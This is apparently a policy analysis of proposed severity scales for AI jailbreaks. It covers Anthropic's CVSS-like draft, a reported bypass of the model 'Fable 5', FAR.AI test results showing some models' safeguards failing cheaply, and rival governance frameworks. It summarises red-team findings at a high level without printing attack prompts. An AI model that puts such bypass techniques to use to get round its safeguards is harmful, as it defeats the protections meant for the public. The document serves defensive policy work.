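Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in November 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could do so at the time. In that case, the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

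Even "December 2021" is too vague a date, because the software's maintainers released a patch that month and attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by studying its patch. The capability gain could therefore have dropped sharply within a few weeks.

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates the qualities of a flaw that stay constant from those that change over time, so a reader can see both how bad the flaw is in itself and how threatening it is now. Log4Shell, for example, has a CVSS score of 10, and the core of that score doesn't fall as time passes. A CJS level combines inherent severity and current threat, so someone who sees only "CJS-0" can't tell a jailbreak that was never dangerous from one that rival tools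 have overtaken.

### Scoring the Fable 5 report

Public evidence about Amazon's bypass is good enough to score some of the axes and not others.

| Axis | Public evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero on Anthropic's evidence. Officials claimed much more but published nothing to score |
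| Breadth | The technique exposed several flaws | Above zero, but there is no public count of the types of flaw or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An ordinary request for repairs worked, but the researchers then took several manual steps | Perhaps in the middle. Nobody has published how often the technique worked before the fix |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, and the press described it within days | Low on June 12, much higher by June 16 |

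On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the last three rows don't matter. The discoverability score shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. At the time of the order, knowledge of the technique was mostly confined to Amazon, Anthropic, the government and perhaps a few other companies. The dispute made the technique easier to find, and four days later Willison was quoting a description of it from The Atlantic.

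The scale would have reduced much of the argument to whether other available models could do the same work, which Anthropic and CAISI could have tested together in days. If they had found that the bypass gave experts something no other model offered, the total would have been well above zero, and Anthropic would have had no discretion to reduce it.

But a score of zero might not have changed the government's decision. Officials appear to have worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more widely, and the CJS scale grades only the jailbreak. A trivial bypass gets the same score whether the model is extremely dangerous or harmless. A low score also would not have eased the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, since anyone using that less protected model would have had less need for a jailbreak.

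The NSA may have made a worse finding than Amazon's. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a June 17 WIRED report that the NSA had found ways past limits on the model's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic maintained on June 30 that all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 had been minor. If the account is right, though, officials had evidence of a much broader failure, and a scale for hacking can't measure the chemistry and biology part of it.

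The officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. That standard would also have made the score irrelevant, because even a CJS-0 jailbreak would have counted as a failure. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A severity scale is useful only to an authority that accepts this and will tolerate some jailbreaks.

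### Objections to the draft

Anthropic is the scale's main author and would benefit from low scores on its own models. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that the companies listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone how quickly to fix the problems. The rule against lowering a total only partly limits a developer's ability to play down its own models' risk, because the process ends before there is a total if the developer scores the capability gain at zero.

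Anthropic's partners have their own interests. Amazon invests in Anthropic and reported the bypass, while Google sells competing models. These differences make a shared bias less likely, but they don't make the group neutral. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, proposes moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. The newsletter's author discloses that he is also a founding member. Anthropic has asked for criticism from academia, industry, civil society and government. It concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but thinks a common language for approximate severity is still worth having.

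The baseline is a bigger problem, because Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with publicly deployed tools, including weaker AI models, so its scores will fall as those tools improve. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers. It designed Fable 5's filters on the same principle, with the aim of blocking the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't. This is a reason not to worry about each widely shared ability, but it doesn't address the growing total of such abilities.

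It is also unclear whether a rival model counts as available if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. If the abilities behind those weaker safeguards count as available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that only matches them scores zero, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. If they don't count, a jailbreak can score high even though an attacker could get the same help from another model for under $300. This point alone could lead Anthropic and a government to opposite results, even if both applied the draft in good faith.

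Adding the four scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gives experts abilities they can get nowhere else, but it works on few tasks, takes great effort to use, and is known only to its discoverer. It scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Another gives slight help on a few tasks, is fairly easy to use, and is fairly well known. It scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agency worried about foreign intelligence services would care far more about the first.

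Adding the scores is defensible if they work like logarithms. If each point triples the danger, for example, adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities they stand for, such as the harm per attack and the number of people able to carry one out. Anthropic hints at this by calling the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But a point must then be worth the same on every axis, so that making a secret technique one point better known adds as much danger as making the model one point more useful to experts. Anthropic says it is basing the scale on its experience in preventing misuse and on feedback from partners and the government. That may be a sensible start, but it doesn't show that points are equal across axes.

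Resilient Cyber also objects that the score ignores where a model is used. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's working systems than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS had a similar weakness, and the newsletter says the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a framework that accounts for more circumstances, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw.

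### What should a government do at each level?

Anthropic's draft doesn't link the levels to government action, though such a link was part of what officials wanted in June. An official with a CJS-2 finding would still have no guidance on whether to ask for a patch or order a shutdown. Anthropic has committed only to actions of its own. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

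A rival proposal, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), would have the government run a permanent process through CAISI and the NSA. The Washington think tank published it four days before Fable 5's controls ended. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and grade it on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks covers how dangerous the released content is and whether people could get it otherwise, and resembles Anthropic's capability gain. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale, covers whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an AI agent's extended work.

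Fable 5 shows why the depth of testing might matter. CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days. Officials who saw only the first result would have underestimated what the technique could be made to do.

CNAS lists increasingly strong responses to a jailbreak: patching it, fixing the safeguards more generally, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It also suggests strengthening the computer systems that attackers are likely to target. Having CAISI and the NSA score jailbreaks would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but create another one if the same government has already restricted the model. CNAS does not assign a response to each score, so officials could agree on a score and still choose very different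 responses.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes deciding the response in advance. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, much as the US government does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would publish the levels within six months. The levels would grade how dangerous a model is, which is closer to what seems to have worried officials in June, so a developer would get less credit for showing that a rival's model is just as dangerous.

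### Has anyone adopted a common scale?

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic and Google belong to the Forum and also worked on the CJS draft, so the proposal may be that draft's successor, but this is an inference. OpenAI is also a member, and its support would matter because Anthropic did not name it among its drafting partners.

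There is no public sign that a government has adopted either scale. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities by early August. The framework measures the models themselves, so a developer could have a test result and still disagree with officials about how serious a jailbreak was.

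Most developers would also need a way to receive jailbreak reports before they could score them. Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had a concrete one.

### Common thresholds for all companies

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues) proposed a minimum threshold that all companies would use to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, along with a common procedure for measuring it. This decision comes at an earlier stage than a severity scale, which applies once someone has broken a safeguard. Companies could still set stricter limits of their own.

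Existing thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High level for hacking and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical level had no counterpart at the other companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy set no threshold for hacking.

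The proposal converts these different wordings into expected harm per year, using the same kind of calculation as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each type of attack, analysts multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the results with and without AI.

A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, which users can copy and strip of safeguards. Suppose a model would add $14 million of harm a year as a public service. Using invented multipliers, it would add $2.8 million if only selected customers had access (0.2) and $21 million if its weights were open (1.5).

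The method makes companies' limits comparable, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this by 1% would add $5 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. If analysts counted only the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the same 1% would be $166 million. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as a baseline without AI, although an estimate made in 2026 may already include some losses from AI-assisted crime. They describe their other values, including success rates and release multipliers, as their own illustrative assumptions, which better data should replace.

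Applying the method to biological weapons only identified which evidence was missing, because the existing evidence was too thin to support any numerical minimum. A developer and an agency could use those gaps to decide which trials to pay for, but until someone runs the trials, a common threshold for biology would rest on little more than judgement.

Anterola and colleagues propose a different method for assessing AI that automates AI research, because its dangers don't follow one particular path to harm. They would measure the pace of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They consider this method compatible with the wording of all three companies' policies.

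A common threshold would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by setting itself a loose limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Auditors could use a shared procedure now, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement would need an oversight body that can impose consequences.

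### Terms to settle before the next dispute

Even without a full scale or common thresholds, a developer and an authority could agree on a few terms before a release, starting with a dated baseline. For example, they might compare a new model with everything publicly available on its release day, and also with everything publicly available on January 1, 2026, to keep the gradual rise in total risk visible. As in CVSS, they would record both results, so that a high figure for one would be visible even if the other was low.

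The two sides could also agree on a list of comparison models. Anthropic chose the models for its own replication test in June, so critics could suspect it of picking favourable ones. A list of six, for example, could include an open-weight model and at least one with weak safeguards. The agreement should state whether testers may jailbreak the listed models, since the FAR.AI results show how much jailbreaking can change the outcome. Independent testers already cover enough models to help draw up the list. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 model releases and results for 54 models on its two benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. But those benchmarks measure how often safeguards fail, so testers would still have to establish what an attacker gains when they do.

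A test plan needs a pass mark and a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the parties agree that a bypass adds nothing important if a rival model can do at least 80% of the tasks the bypass unlocked. If the rival does 27 out of 30, or 90%, the developer declares a pass. But with only 30 tasks, the rival's true rate could be as low as about 76% at the 95% confidence level, so an official who expected the test to rule out anything below 80% declares a failure. A score of 45 out of 50, also 90%, would just pass under the official's rule as well. The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing on the rule and the number of tasks beforehand, as in an equivalence test.

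The tasks should stay secret, or a developer could adjust its filters to them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for a similar reason, to keep them out of training data. The two sides could agree on the rules and let an outside tester choose and hold the tasks. To address the officials' concern in the Fable 5 case, the plan would also have to include tasks that only the underlying model can do, and test whether the same bypass unlocks them.

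Safeguards can have their own minimum standard. FAR.AI introduced one with its leaderboard, consisting entirely of defences that some developers already run. When asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak, developers could fairly reply that this was impossible, but they would find it hard to say so of FAR.AI's standard. The standard doesn't measure added risk, but if a model met it, officials would have less reason to treat one minor bypass as a sign of general neglect.

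Each finding needs an expiry date that depends on the result. If a model is far ahead of its rivals, they may catch up within months, so a restriction based on that finding could lapse after 90 days unless new tests support it. A finding that bypassing a model's filters adds no risk, because other models already give the same help, can last longer, particularly if one of those models is open-weight and can't be withdrawn. If they are all hosted services, their developers might block the same request, and the bypass would again provide help that is hard to get elsewhere. Either kind of finding should also expire when the developer substantially changes the model or its filters.

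Officials are unlikely to give up the power to act immediately on classified evidence, but they could agree to show that evidence to testers with security clearance within a fixed number of days, and to lift the restriction if the testers could not reproduce the danger. Anthropic might have accepted these terms in June, since it complained that the order gave it nothing specific to answer.
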